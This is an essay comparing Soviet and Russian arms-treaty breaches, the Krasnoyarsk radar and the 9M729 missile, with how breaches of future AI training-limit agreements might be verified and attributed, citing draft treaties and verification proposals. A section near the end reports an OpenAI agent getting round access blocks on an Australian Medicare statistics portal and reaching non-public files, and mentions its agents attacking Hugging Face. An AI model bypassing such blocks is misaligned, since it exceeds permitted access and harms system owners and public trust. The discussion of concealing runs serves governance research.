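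Outsiders could roughly date the decision to build the Krasnoyarsk radar, but the date did not identify who made it. After a satellite found the station in 1983, American analysts estimated that the Soviets must have planned it at least five years earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times. If they counted from the discovery, this meant 1978 or before, about a year off from the government's approval of the plan in September 1979. Anyone who then assumed that the country's leader was responsible would have blamed Brezhnev, but Votintsev, who was there, blamed Ogarkov and Ustinov.

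## Official statements and expert readings of the 9M729 decision

There is no insider's account of the 9M729, so any attempt to identify who ordered the missile has to start with what Russian officials have said about the INF Treaty since 2000. They made clear that they disliked the treaty, but because they deny that Russia violated it, they have said almost nothing about who decided to do so.

### Complaints about the treaty, 2000 to 2013

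The threats to leave began in Putin's first year as president. *Saving the INF Treaty* (Mizin 2018) reports that in 2000 Putin and several senior officers linked the INF Treaty to the ABM Treaty, which the United States was considering leaving, and suggested that Russia might leave the first if the Americans left the second. They also called the INF Treaty a Cold War relic that denied Russia weapons many other countries had. Russia Matters, a Harvard website on Russian affairs, dates the hints to the months after the United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002, and attributes them mainly to Russia's belief that it was militarily weaker than the West in Europe.

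These two motives were different. A threat tied to the ABM Treaty was a bargaining move, and Russia had no more use for it once the bargain had failed. Military weakness in Europe would have been a reason to want the missiles whatever Washington did. American intelligence agencies think work on the 9M729 began by the mid-2000s, which is consistent with either motive. But a threat to withdraw from a treaty is poor evidence of a plan to violate it secretly.

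The complaints became more specific in February 2007, when Sergei Ivanov, the Russian defence minister, met Robert Gates at a NATO meeting in Seville. Gates, who had warned of a Soviet nationwide defence in 1986, was now the American defence secretary. The Washington Free Beacon's *Gates* quotes his later Senate testimony that Ivanov approached him about "doing away with the INF Treaty". Ivanov found it ironic that only the United States and Russia could not have the missiles it banned. He promised that Russia would put its new ones in the south and east, to deal with Iran and China. Gates told him that Washington would not support the idea, and wasn't sure he believed the promise.

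Ivanov made his opinion public, even if the conversation that the Free Beacon says two American administrations kept from the Senate was private. Rose Gottemoeller, who then ran the Carnegie Endowment's Moscow office and later negotiated the New START treaty on strategic arms for the United States, wrote in *The INF Conundrum* (2007) that Ivanov and General Yuri Baluyevsky, the Chief of the General Staff, had both publicly called for withdrawal within days of Putin's speech in Munich on 10 February. Ivanov named six countries that were acquiring the missiles, including China, Iran and North Korea. Baluyevsky said that Russia would inevitably leave the treaty unless the Pentagon cancelled the missile defences it planned for Poland and the Czech Republic. In a second article, Gottemoeller (2007) reported that Putin repeated the threat when Gates and Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice visited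 Moscow in October, and said that other countries had to accept the same obligations.

The head of the General Staff, Ivanov as the civilian minister above him, and the president all complained about the treaty in the same year, so the generals had no need to hide their wishes from the Kremlin. Ivanov also chaired the Military-Industrial Commission then and was well placed to know what Novator was building. If he knew that a forbidden missile was nearly ready to fly, he may have been trying to end the ban before it flew. But he may only have wanted the freedom to start such a project, and Gates's account is consistent with both explanations.

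Russia and the United States promoted a worldwide version of the treaty in 2008, but The Moscow Times (2018) says the effort failed. Countries that relied on the missiles the treaty banned had little reason to give them up.

Mizin also reports that in June 2013 Putin told representatives of the defence industry that the Soviet decision to give up intermediate-range missiles had been "questionable at best". American officials had started to raise the new missile with Russia only the month before, according to *The INF Treaty's Two Ghosts* (Ford, 2025). Christopher Ford handled the dispute at the White House and the State Department during Donald Trump's first term. Anyone from Novator who was listening to Putin would have been reassured that the president had little respect for the treaty. However, Putin was criticising Gorbachev's bargain and did not suggest that anyone break it, and it is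 not known whether he had heard about the American complaint. The remark therefore does not show whether he had ordered the missile, or even whether he knew of it.

### The denials

Troitskiy (2014), in *A Crisis of U.S.-Russian Arms Control?*, wrote in February 2014 that Russian officials would not comment on the accusation because they had received no formal complaint, and that they hinted at American violations instead. President Barack Obama wrote to Putin about the missile that July. Yet in February 2017, when the New York Times reported that Russia had deployed it, Putin's spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that nobody had formally notified Russia of a compliance problem. Bodner (2017), in *Russia’s Alleged Nuclear Missile Treaty Violation*, quotes him and notes that the two governments had met in Geneva three months earlier to discuss the matter. Peskov's statement was false if he meant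 the whole dispute, though he may have meant only the reported deployment.

On 6 November 2017 Ford told the Russian ambassador, Anatoly Antonov, that the United States would start developing its own missiles unless Russia returned to compliance. Three weeks later he made the name 9M729 public, and Ryabkov then admitted that the missile existed. According to Mizin, at a December meeting of the treaty's verification commission in Geneva, the Russians cited the exception for cruise missiles not meant for use on land. He says the Americans had just told them the missile's serial number and the date and place of a launch.

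Ryabkov said the 9M729 was a ground-launched missile with a lawful range. According to Mizin, the delegation in Geneva relied on a rule for missiles that were not ground-launched. Both defences could be right only if the Americans had confused two missiles, and no Russian official is known to have made that case in full. The change of argument looks more like a search for an answer than an informed account of what had happened. Perhaps the Defence Ministry had not told the diplomats, or perhaps they knew and had no better defence.

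On 23 January 2019 the two ministries held a joint briefing in Moscow, where they displayed the missile's launcher and container but showed the missile itself only in a diagram. Podvig (2019), in *Moscow shows the 9M729 missile*, reported Russia's claim that a larger warhead and different guidance made the missile 53 centimetres longer than the 9M728. Russia also said that the two missiles had virtually the same fuel tank and engine, so the new one flew 480 kilometres instead of 490. Lieutenant General Mikhail Matveyevskiy, who commanded the army's rocket forces and artillery, said that every surface-to-surface missile tested at the site between 2008 and 2014 had stayed below the treaty's limit.

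The claim about range depends on what fills the extra half metre. Pavel Luzin, a Russian military analyst, puts the added volume at about 100 litres. In *A Farewell to Arms Control*, he says he thinks fuel probably fills it and the missile can exceed the limit many times over. By Fabian Hoffmann's figures for the engine, 100 litres of fuel would add about 400 kilometres. That would break the limit even if the official range of the older 9M728 is correct, but the new missile could exceed the limit many times over only if the 9M728 also flies much further than Russia admits.

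Podvig thought Matveyevskiy's statement was strong, and that the Americans should now say directly whether it was false. He noticed a possible loophole. The table of tests shown at the briefing left out naval missiles, and it was unclear whether Matveyevskiy's statement covered them. By then two ministries had committed themselves to a range of 480 kilometres. If that figure was wrong, somebody in the Defence Ministry knew it, but the diplomats on the platform may have believed it.

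### The moratorium

Putin suspended Russia's compliance by decree in March 2019, a month after the United States gave notice that it would leave. When the treaty ended in August, Moscow promised not to deploy ground-based missiles in the banned ranges unless the United States did. Meduza's *Russia has abandoned its intermediate-range missile moratorium* explains that Moscow never published the exact terms and that nobody had a right to check them. The promise apparently did not cover production or testing.

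In October 2020 Putin extended his offer of a moratorium to the 9M729, although his government still called the missile lawful. Russia would hold it back if NATO made a similar promise, and the two sides would inspect each other's sites, including the American missile-defence bases in eastern Europe. Fabian Hoffmann argues in The Insider that Russia could never credibly have offered a moratorium, because it already had a missile that exceeded the limit. Andrey Baklitskiy, an arms control specialist, saw the offer as an invitation to discuss what should replace the treaty. Podvig said the war in Ukraine might have been averted if Washington had seriously taken up the proposal. Tenisheva (2025) quotes Baklitskiy and Podvig in *New Missile Crisis or No Real Change?*.

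The offer shows that by 2020 Putin considered the deployment of this missile his decision. Gorbachev had shown the same power over the Krasnoyarsk radar when he announced a halt to its construction. The offer also suggests that Putin understood which missile was the problem, though he would almost certainly have known this after seven years of American complaints. It does not show that he had authorised the missile's development in the 2000s.

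On 4 August 2025 the Foreign Ministry announced that Russia no longer considered itself bound by the moratorium. Putin had just said that a new ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, was going into mass production, and most commentators connected the two. Ukraine's foreign minister told Reuters that Russia had fired the 9M729 at his country 23 times since late August, and twice in 2022, according to The Moscow Times' *Kyiv Says Russia Using Missile That Sank INF Treaty Against Ukraine* (2025). If his count is right, the army had the missile ready during the moratorium but fired very few until the Foreign Ministry ended it. This suggests central control, although an earlier shortage of missiles might also explain it.

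Peskov told reporters not to expect an announcement when the president decided on deployments, because defence was "a sensitive and non-public matter". So the lack of a published order for the 9M729 is no reason to think that Putin never gave one.

### The generals' lost missiles

In a post on Arms Control Wonk, Krepon compares the 9M729 with the radar. The Soviet General Staff had hated the INF Treaty and the way Gorbachev negotiated it, and Krepon thinks the Russian General Staff felt the same. He guesses that the generals wanted to recover what Gorbachev had given away, and that Putin agreed. He calls this speculation and offers no evidence of a meeting or an order.

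There is good evidence for the resentment. Chekov (2024), in *Five Years without the INF Treaty*, finds that the loss of the Oka contributed to criticism of the treaty among Russian officers and in the defence industry long afterwards. Chekov, a researcher at the Foreign Ministry's university, MGIMO, shares some of the grievance. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and the treaty did not cover missiles on ships and aircraft, of which the Americans had more.

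But the army did not need the 9M729 to replace the Oka. It already had the Iskander-M, a ballistic missile that the United States did not accuse of breaking the treaty. War on the Rocks, an American defence website, describes the Oka as the Iskander-M's forerunner. Luzin considers the 9M729 an upgrade of a different Soviet weapon, the KS-122, a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty had also abolished. The grievance over the Oka can explain why officers would have welcomed the end of the treaty, but not why they chose this missile.

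Krepon's comparison with Krasnoyarsk is also flawed. Ustinov could have had a lawful radar by paying more for it, but if the army wanted to hit targets 2,000 kilometres away with missiles launched from its own trucks, it had no lawful option. If Krepon is right, the 9M729 was a central decision and the radar was not, at least in the sense used here.

### A decision in the Kremlin

Other writers leave out the generals and attribute the decision directly to the leadership. Leitenberg is the most specific. Besides counting back to 1999, he points out that the presumed decision followed NATO's first eastward expansion and that Russian military spending began to rise steeply a few years later. The expansion is a plausible motive for rearmament in general, but Igor Korotchenko, a Russian military commentator, gave a different account of the meeting Leitenberg has in mind. He said that in April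 1999 the Security Council approved three decrees on the nuclear weapons complex, covering tactical nuclear weapons, small-scale nuclear experiments and supercomputers. The first might have touched on warheads for cruise missiles, but nothing in his description suggests a missile that would break the INF Treaty.

*The INF Treaty*, an article in the American journal Strategic Studies Quarterly, gives a later date. In its account, Moscow tried in 2007 to bring other countries into the treaty, and when that failed, "the Kremlin decided to covertly violate the treaty" by developing the 9M729. The dates are a problem for this account, though it makes good political sense. Ford recalls that Gottemoeller, as an American official in 2016, dated the first illegal test to 2008. A missile that flew in 2008 must have been in development before the diplomacy failed. At most, the leadership could have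 decided then to go ahead with a missile that already existed.

The 2008 date also complicates the usual talk of "Putin's decision". Dmitry Medvedev was president from May 2008 until 2012, with Putin as prime minister, so much of the testing took place while Medvedev was formally commander-in-chief. Putin probably remained the more powerful of the two, but claims that the president approved the tests should specify which of them is meant.

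### A mistake by the military

Podvig was for some time the best-known sceptic. In February 2017 he told Bodner he was fairly confident that "we are not talking about a blatant, deliberate violation". He said Russia might have been reading the treaty differently or might not have read it carefully, since legal oversight had "never been a strength of the Russian military".

A breach of that kind could have been technical. If engineers had fired a naval missile on land from anything but a fixed launcher used solely for testing, it would have counted as a forbidden ground-launched missile, even if it was never meant for the army. Jeffrey Lewis had already rejected this explanation for the 9M729 in a 2015 post on Arms Control Wonk. The missile had an army designation and, according to the State Department, its own launcher, so it could not be the result of lazy testing of a naval weapon.

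Lewis turned out to be right about the launcher, which Russia displayed in 2019. By then Podvig had changed his emphasis as well. In the abstract of Podvig (2019), *Carelessly squandered*, he still considers it unclear whether, or how far, the missile broke the treaty, and he blames Washington for refusing to publish its evidence. His complaint that outsiders cannot tell is fair as far as the flight data are concerned. But he also writes that Moscow answered the accusations with "non-specific lies", and he no longer says that the breach was probably inadvertent.

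Pyotr Topychkanov of the Carnegie Moscow Center argued in Bodner's article that Russia could not have tested an intermediate-range missile in secret from Kapustin Yar because it would have had to arrange the flight with a Central Asian government. His argument is persuasive for ballistic missiles, but a cruise missile can turn, so it can cover a long distance without leaving the country.

Mizin also doubted that Moscow had broken the treaty deliberately. He suspected brinkmanship, perhaps meant to make the Americans more flexible about missile defence. But a bargaining chip is useful only if the other side knows about it, and Russia denied for more than four years that the 9M729 existed.

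Weak legal oversight is still a reasonable explanation for the early work, since designers may have begun without asking a lawyer. It is harder to believe for the later tests, because the truck launches apparently all stopped short of 500 kilometres. The Defence Ministry also had arms control expertise near the top. Antonov, the ambassador whom Ford warned, had been Russia's chief negotiator for New START and was then a deputy defence minister from 2011 to 2016.

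### How much freedom the army and the bureaus had

Russian industry had reasons to want the 9M729. Luzin traces Russia's work on long-range cruise missiles to 1996, under Yeltsin. Soviet missiles had used an engine made in Ukraine, so Russian firms went back to a late-1970s design from an Omsk bureau that had lost the original competition. They built short-range engines first and could not produce the long-range one until about 2015. Luzin thinks the 9M728 was an intermediate stage that let the firms practise while they improved the engine. The naval Kalibr, new air-launched missiles and the 9M729 followed at about the same time.

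This looks like institutional momentum. Once the country had paid for an engine and guidance for missiles launched from ships and aircraft, a truck-launched version cost relatively little more. Gottemoeller said in 2007 that extending the range of an existing missile would be technically simple for Russian industry. But Luzin believes the Kremlin had intended to abandon the treaty since 2007, and he does not claim that industry acted alone. He does expect state firms to bargain for money, but in the period after the treaty ended.

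His figures also make an unauthorised project less likely. Russia could build no more than several dozen long-range cruise missiles a year. Every engine used in a 9M729 left one fewer for the navy or the air force, and Novator could hardly have decided how to divide engines among the services. The launcher carries four missiles instead of the Iskander's two, so somebody must have ordered a new vehicle. In December 2017 the United States sanctioned a second design bureau, Titan, along with Novator. The 9M729 also went through state acceptance trials, which a weapon undergoes when the Defence Ministry intends to buy it.

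Other Russian weapons of the period had similarly mixed origins. Fear of American missile defences and Western conventional weapons was the main reason for projects such as the Avangard, a hypersonic glider, and the Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Unfinished Soviet research, hopes of industrial benefits and influential supporters also contributed, to degrees that varied by weapon. Design bureaus could therefore revive an old idea and lobby for it, but the expensive projects needed political support to continue. Putin presented several of them to parliament himself in March 2018, so he did not leave missiles entirely to his subordinates.

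The army probably had more freedom than the bureaus. According to another War on the Rocks article, the commanders-in-chief of the services and their staffs plan and design their own future forces. An army staff might well have wanted its own long-range missile rather than have to ask the navy for one. Russia apparently has no successor to the Big Five, according to Anya Fink's CNA study *The General Staff’s Throw-Weight* (2024). A request for such a missile could therefore reach the president without comment from the Foreign Ministry.

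However, the CNA study qualifies Krepon's account of generals united against arms control. Russian military writers value treaties that make the future size of strategic forces predictable, and are interested in limits on conventional intermediate-range weapons. Officers worried about American missiles in Europe had a reason to keep the INF Treaty.

The project therefore most likely began as a proposal from the army or industry, which the political leadership approved with at least a general idea of what the missile could do. This is an inference from the number of organisations that had to cooperate, and credible testimony to the contrary would overturn it. It also does not establish whether anyone told the leaders, before they approved the project, that the missile would break the treaty.

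### Why Russia did not withdraw

If Putin wanted these missiles and had the right to leave the INF Treaty, it is odd that he did not leave. The United States had openly left the ABM Treaty in 2002 after giving six months' notice, and the INF Treaty required the same notice.

One explanation, published by the Carnegie Endowment (2019), is that the Kremlin waited for Washington to withdraw from the INF Treaty first, as Trump eventually did, because withdrawing would have brought Russia widespread international criticism. This explains Russian behaviour well from about 2014, when an American withdrawal became conceivable. It is less convincing for 2008, because nobody in Moscow could have counted on the Americans to leave a decade later and take the blame.

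Another answer is that withdrawing from the INF Treaty would have freed the Americans from its limits too. Soviet leaders had been terrified of the Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which Gorbachev called "a gun to our temple". Chekov shows that the fear was exaggerated, because the Soviet military put the missile's range at 2,500 kilometres when it was only 1,800, too short to reach Moscow. But he argues that the United States still has more to gain from such missiles than Russia, because NATO now extends much closer to the Russian border. By cheating, Russia could have the missiles while the Americans went without. That advantage lasted until at least 2017, when Washington first authorised research on a missile of its own.

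Luzin, on the other hand, thinks the Kremlin knew that American nuclear missiles would not return to Europe. If he is right, withdrawing from the INF Treaty would have harmed Russia much less, and it is harder to explain why Russia kept the missile secret. But Russian officials constantly complained that American missile-defence bases could launch cruise missiles, which suggests that they took the danger more seriously than he thinks, unless the complaints were only for show.

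Timing may also have mattered. Russia wanted New START, which it was negotiating in 2009 and 2010, and the US Senate would have been unlikely to approve a new treaty with a country that had just withdrawn from the INF Treaty.

All of these answers assume that someone weighed withdrawal against cheating and chose to cheat, but it is possible that nobody did. The diplomats could have been trying to extend the treaty to other countries while the army and Novator tested a missile the treaty banned, and the leaders who received papers from both groups may have felt no need to reconcile them. That would explain why Russia complained about the treaty so openly in 2007, which would have been strange if it was planning to violate the treaty in secret. The fact that Russia did not withdraw is therefore weaker evidence of a deliberate plan than it seems.

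### Putin's responsibility after 2013

The later years are easier to judge. Putin had received the accusation in a letter from the American president by July 2014 at the latest, as Gorbachev had in 1986 over the radar. He also took over the chairmanship of the Military-Industrial Commission in 2014. The missile was not yet in service, so he could have stopped it without withdrawing anything from the troops. Production went ahead, and in March 2017 General Paul Selva, the second most senior American officer, confirmed to Congress that Russia had deployed the missile. The Hudson Institute's *Why Russia Is Cheating on the INF Treaty* reports that he said Russia had done so deliberately, to threaten NATO. Selva could only infer the motive, but the Russian government had not overlooked the problem, since it deployed the missile after nearly four years of complaints.

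Ford warned Antonov that the Americans would develop their own missiles, but might drop some of their plans if Russia complied. This was a further test because it gave Moscow a concrete reason to reconsider, but Russia continued to build and deploy the 9M729. In May 2018 Sergei Ryzhkov, the head of the Defence Ministry's nuclear risk reduction centre, accused Washington of preparing to destroy the treaty, according to The Moscow Times. The soldiers, the diplomats and the president's spokesman all defended the same position, and no Russian ministry offered a rival version.

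Putin either knew the 9M729's true range or did not want to know it. His generals may have told him that the missile flew 480 kilometres, as Zaikov gave Gorbachev a selective account of the biological weapons. Putin would then have defended in good faith a missile he believed was lawful, and the American refusal to publish evidence would have confirmed his suspicions of the United States. But Gorbachev was losing control of his government by 1990, while Putin was still in control of his and could have sent someone he trusted to measure a fuel tank. With a major treaty at stake, he had good reason to do so.

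From July 2014, then, Putin at least knowingly tolerated the violation. The decision to deploy the missile and keep denying its range was very probably made centrally, because it kept a military advantage that depended on continued American compliance. But Putin may not have planned the breach from the start. He could have first learned of the problem from Obama and then decided that a finished missile was worth more to him than the treaty, particularly in the summer of 2014, a few months after he had annexed Crimea.

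## What the cases suggest about breaches of AI agreements

American officials knew the designation of the 9M729 missile and the coordinates of its tests, but they could only guess who had ordered it. A government that caught another government breaking an agreement on AI would probably be in the same position. No binding international agreement limits the training of AI models yet, so there are only proposals to examine. Most of them deal more with how to detect a violation than with who would commit it.

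### Who the proposals expect to cheat

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) is one of the most detailed drafts. It comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that thinks superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone if anyone built it soon. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban large training runs. A training run is the computation that sets a model's internal parameters, and its size is the number of elementary calculations, called floating-point operations (FLOP), that it uses. The coalition would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a declared facility that is open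 to monitoring.

Scher and colleagues name two threats: countries outside the agreement and covert state-backed projects in member countries. They also consider private offenders, such as someone who assembles an illegal cluster from loose chips, but leave policing them mainly to their own governments. Each party would have to keep every firm on its territory below the limit, set up an agency that can punish offenders, and report and halt any illegal run it discovered.

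This works only if the government wants to find the run. If it does not, the draft relies on foreign intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. However, an inspection needs the consent of the whole Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could apparently veto an inspection of its own sites.

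In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a working paper led by researchers at the American research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues look for methods that would work even against a state determined to hide a violation. The party proving compliance can be a government or a private institution. The researchers also ask how anyone could tell whether a government had backed a company's violation, and suggest requiring host governments to report violations. A host government should normally notice an illegal run on its territory before foreign inspectors do. Its silence would therefore suggest that it backed the violation, while a report would suggest that the firm acted without its backing.

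*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), from Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative, defines verification as a process by which states assess each other's compliance. It assumes that armies and intelligence services will use AI for secret purposes and that a treaty may have to cover even those uses. Earlier work also focused on governments. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher, 2024) concentrated on development involving states, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts its methods by the access they need from the suspected nation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) comes closer to examining the firms themselves, because it proposes audits of governance practices as well as of models and information security.

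It makes sense to worry most about governments, since they can hide a facility and imprison people who talk about it. But the state in proposals for AI agreements is usually the single calculating actor of Allison's first model, which described Moscow poorly.

The proposals use Soviet-era treaties mainly as models. Scher and colleagues borrow the ABM Treaty's ban on interfering with the other side's satellites and the INF Treaty's monitoring of missile factories. They cite the BWC as a precedent for regular review conferences, and mention Russian non-compliance with the INF Treaty in a footnote on how treaties of unlimited duration end. They add that a precedent shows that a provision is feasible, not that it will work.

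Harack and colleagues present the INF Treaty as an achievement of better verification. That is fair for the years when inspections took place, but the treaty provided for only thirteen years of them. They ended in 2001, some years before the first reported tests of the 9M729. Neither group of authors uses the Soviet cases to predict who inside a state would break an AI agreement, so any such prediction is an extrapolation from those cases.

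### A training run above the limit

Suppose a state has accepted the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, and a foreign intelligence service discovers that a data centre there has completed a run of 10²⁵. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, working at half their top speed, would take about two years to reach 10²⁴. The time for 2,000 of these chips to do ten times as much follows:

16 chips × 730 days × 10 ÷ 2,000 chips ≈ 58 days

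The chips would cost about $60 million at 2025 prices. A project of this size might escape notice for a while. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with 10,000 such chips, but are unsure about one with 1,000. However, nobody would start such a project by accident. A firm that went slightly over the limit might have miscounted, since the draft counts large searches for good training settings as training, but that mistake would hardly explain a tenfold excess.

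If a breach was a central decision, the leadership wanted a model that the other parties had agreed not to build. The best evidence of such a decision would be a written requirement that no lawful training run could meet, money from a defence or intelligence budget, and an order, given before the run began, to leave the data centre off the register. A minister's signature on the plan for the data centre would be much weaker evidence, because the minister may have approved the building without knowing what it was for.

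An official might instead knowingly tolerate a breach. Suppose a regulator notices the data centre's electricity use in the second week of a run, and the firm asks to finish because stopping would waste computing time and upset its investors. The regulator lets it continue. An investigator should look for a dated message to an official with the power to stop the run, stating how large it was. The official's motive could be an ordinary one, like Ustinov's when he chose Yeniseysk because it was a cheaper place to build.

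The draft agreement does not allow for such motives. Under it, any unauthorised development above its limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". This rule is sensible for stopping a dangerous run quickly, but an investigator who took it as an explanation of the breach would repeat the mistake of the senators who thought the Krasnoyarsk radar must be part of a nationwide missile defence.

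A firm could also have acted on its own. If it planned the run and paid for the chips before the agreement took effect, and nobody changed the schedule, the violation resulted from institutional momentum. Its purchase orders and engineering plans would predate the agreement, and its staff would probably have discussed the run openly. The firm's leaders might instead have knowingly broken the limit to get ahead of a competitor. That would be a deliberate violation, although the state's leaders did not make the decision.

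One sign of a deliberate violation would be a series of smaller jobs, each just under 10²⁴ FLOP and each continuing where the last one stopped. This would resemble the 9M729's flights from trucks, which apparently all ended short of 500 kilometres. It would show that somebody had studied the rule, but not whether that person worked for the firm or for a ministry.

In a case of concealment from superiors, the firm gives its government false figures, and the government passes them on to the coalition. Investigators would hope to find the true figures in the firm's records, the false ones in the government's files, and officials who acted on the false ones, for example by scheduling safety tests for a much smaller model. Finding false figures in the government's files would not be enough to show that officials believed them, just as the arrival of Zaikov's selective letter about biological weapons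 on Gorbachev's desk doesn't prove that Gorbachev believed it. Concealment could also happen within the government, for example if an intelligence agency falsely told the foreign ministry that the agency's data centre only ran old models.

Most of the technology under discussion would not settle which of these had happened. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Three use security features in the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. These can reveal what the chips did but not who gave the order, just as a satellite could not identify who gave the order at Krasnoyarsk. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work, which might identify that person. Baker and colleagues consider these three cheaper and quicker to set up, but of uncertain reliability.

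Confidentiality makes the problem worse, because the technical tests might show only whether a firm had complied, to protect its trade secrets. Baker and colleagues would allow more intrusive checks after an ambiguous result, perhaps eventually letting inspectors read the firm's code. But the code would not identify the person who had approved the run. Inspectors would need emails, budgets and meeting minutes to find that out, and a government would be even more reluctant to share those.

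### State bureaus and private developers

The Soviet design bureaus belonged to the state and had one customer. A bureau that wanted to build something illegal needed money, factory space and test ranges from several other organisations. This is the main reason for thinking that Russia's political leaders approved the 9M729. The same reasoning would be much weaker for an AI firm, because leading AI developers are mostly private and can buy or rent chips with their own money. A large illegal training run would therefore not imply that a minister had approved it. A secret government project would be more like the Soviet cases. Scher and colleagues think large secret state-run AI facilities probably don't exist today, but might appear as governments recognise what is at stake.

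Private firms also have a different reason to cheat. A Soviet bureau wanted orders, and it could receive them while the weapon remained secret. A firm that trains an illegal model to sell has to show it to customers, and a surprisingly capable product would make rivals and inspectors suspicious. This should deter some firms, but not one that used the model only for its own research. Baker and colleagues warn that checks on public products would miss such uses.

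AI offers a closer parallel to the gap in knowledge between Soviet officials and weapons designers. Dobrynin's diplomats did not know what their own country's missiles could do, and officials may understand a frontier model even less. Novator's engineers must have known roughly how far their missile would fly, but AI developers cannot confidently predict what a model will be able to do before they train it. This is why Scher and colleagues chose to limit computation instead of capabilities. A limit on computation also makes it easier to establish who knew about a breach, because engineers estimate the size of a training run in advance. Under a limit on capabilities, an official who had to judge whether a model was dangerous could plausibly say that nobody had been sure.

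Blame is also harder to assign when AI work spans several countries. The Krasnoyarsk radar stood on Soviet soil and belonged to the Soviet Defence Ministry, whereas an AI firm in one country may employ an engineer in a second to run chips in a third. An investigator might have to work out which government should have known about a violation before asking whether it did. Baker and colleagues mention that it is also difficult to decide whether the company that rents out the chips or the customer who uses them is responsible.

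### The Medicare portal

In all four explanations, a person chose to do the forbidden thing or at least let it continue. An incident in Australia in 2026, which broke no treaty and did little damage, shows that this may not always be true of AI.

On 18 June an OpenAI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks by itself, was researching public spending on medicines. It visited a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the site blocked its access to certain information, and the agent got round the blocks and reached files that were not public. OpenAI said that these included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health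 portal* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its models "took actions we did not intend".

OpenAI's claim is believable because the company had nothing obvious to gain from the names of files on an old statistics server, although a company in its position would say the same thing whether or not it was true. People at OpenAI still decided how much freedom to give the agent and how closely to watch it, so the company was responsible for the conditions in which it acted.

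OpenAI discovered the intrusion during a review prompted by its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It told the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the intrusion. The company apparently did not know about the intrusion before the review, so it could not have reported it then, but any delay after the discovery is harder to excuse. The Australian authorities had not noticed the intrusion either, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an investigation would examine why.

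The news then travelled slowly through the government. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* says that OpenAI wrote to the public mailbox of Services Australia, which runs the portal. The agency told the national cyber security centre on 15 September and the responsible minister at about the same time, and Albanese's office heard on the weekend of 19–20 September. Nobody appears to have hidden anything from him. But if a foreign government had complained on 17 September, the prime minister would have known nothing about the matter, although his officials had known for a week.

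This is a problem for the reporting test that Baker and colleagues propose. A government may stay silent because it is complicit, because a firm has deceived it, or because an email went to the wrong mailbox. A prompt report is ambiguous too, because a government that had ordered a run could denounce the firm once it expected foreigners to find out. The test would be more reliable if the agreement named the officials who had to receive reports and required a record of when they received them.

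The comparison is limited because Australia was the victim, not OpenAI's home government, and Albanese's complaint doesn't show when Washington learned of the intrusion. An agent could also break into a website quickly without anyone noticing, but it could hardly use 2,000 chips for two months unnoticed. Agents inside a firm could more plausibly start many small experiments on a forbidden training method, which managers might discover only later.

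### Management or enforcement

Whether the source of a breach should change the response depends partly on an older argument among scholars of international law and politics. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, American lawyers who had both served in government, argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states generally mean to keep their treaties, because they negotiate agreements that suit them and because following a rule is less trouble than reconsidering it every day. When states fail to comply, the usual causes are vague wording, a government's inability to make its own people comply, or the time that compliance takes. Punishment does little about any of these, so Chayes and Chayes recommended what they called management, which meant openness, consultation, technical help and persistent demands for an explanation.

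George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that this confused cause and effect. States comply with most treaties because most treaties ask them to do little that they would not have done anyway. A "deep" agreement, one that requires a large change in behaviour, also offers a large gain to anyone who cheats while the others comply. The threatened punishment has to grow with that gain. In a simplified form, a state will comply only if

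chance of detection × cost of punishment > gain from cheating

A ban on large training runs would be very deep in this sense, since governments and firms now spend enormous sums on them. The draft by Scher and colleagues starts with consultation, but it allows sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes on AI hardware. Downs and his colleagues would probably find this more credible than a treaty that relied on discussion.

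Their inequality, however, treats the state as one actor. If a firm keeps the gain while its government suffers the sanctions, the punishment deters the firm only if the government passes it on. A government that doesn't know about the run can't pass it on. Enforcement therefore works best when the government ordered the violation or knowingly tolerated it. In the conventional forces dispute, for example, Gorbachev made his generals settle after Washington refused to ratify the CFE Treaty. But enforcement failed with the 9M729, because Putin evidently thought the missile was worth the American sanctions and threats.

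Management is more suitable when a government has lost control of its agencies or never had the information. British and American officials tried patient management with Yeltsin, but it gave him no strong reason to dismiss the generals responsible for the biological weapons programme. His failure to shut the programme down therefore only looks at first like the incapacity that Chayes and Chayes described. Management doesn't explain Krasnoyarsk well either, because the rule on location was clear and the Soviet Union could have afforded to obey it.

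The first step in every case should be to stop any training run in progress, whoever ordered it. For uncertain findings, Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, then moving to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, and finally a temporary shutdown of the suspect's chips and partial penalties. This leaves time to find out who was responsible before the most damaging measures are taken. It helps less once the run is over. The Soviet Union could dismantle a radar, and inspectors could count the tanks it destroyed, but a finished model is a set of files that somebody may already have copied.

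The draft by Scher and colleagues gives a government only 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. In the Medicare case, about nine days passed between OpenAI's email and the news reaching the prime minister's office. A treaty would presumably provide a better contact address than a public mailbox, but five days may still be too few for a government to discover that one of its firms has lied to it. If the deadline passes and the other side assumes guilt, it could attack a country whose leaders are still trying to find out what happened.

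### Compliance offices, whistleblowers and state responsibility

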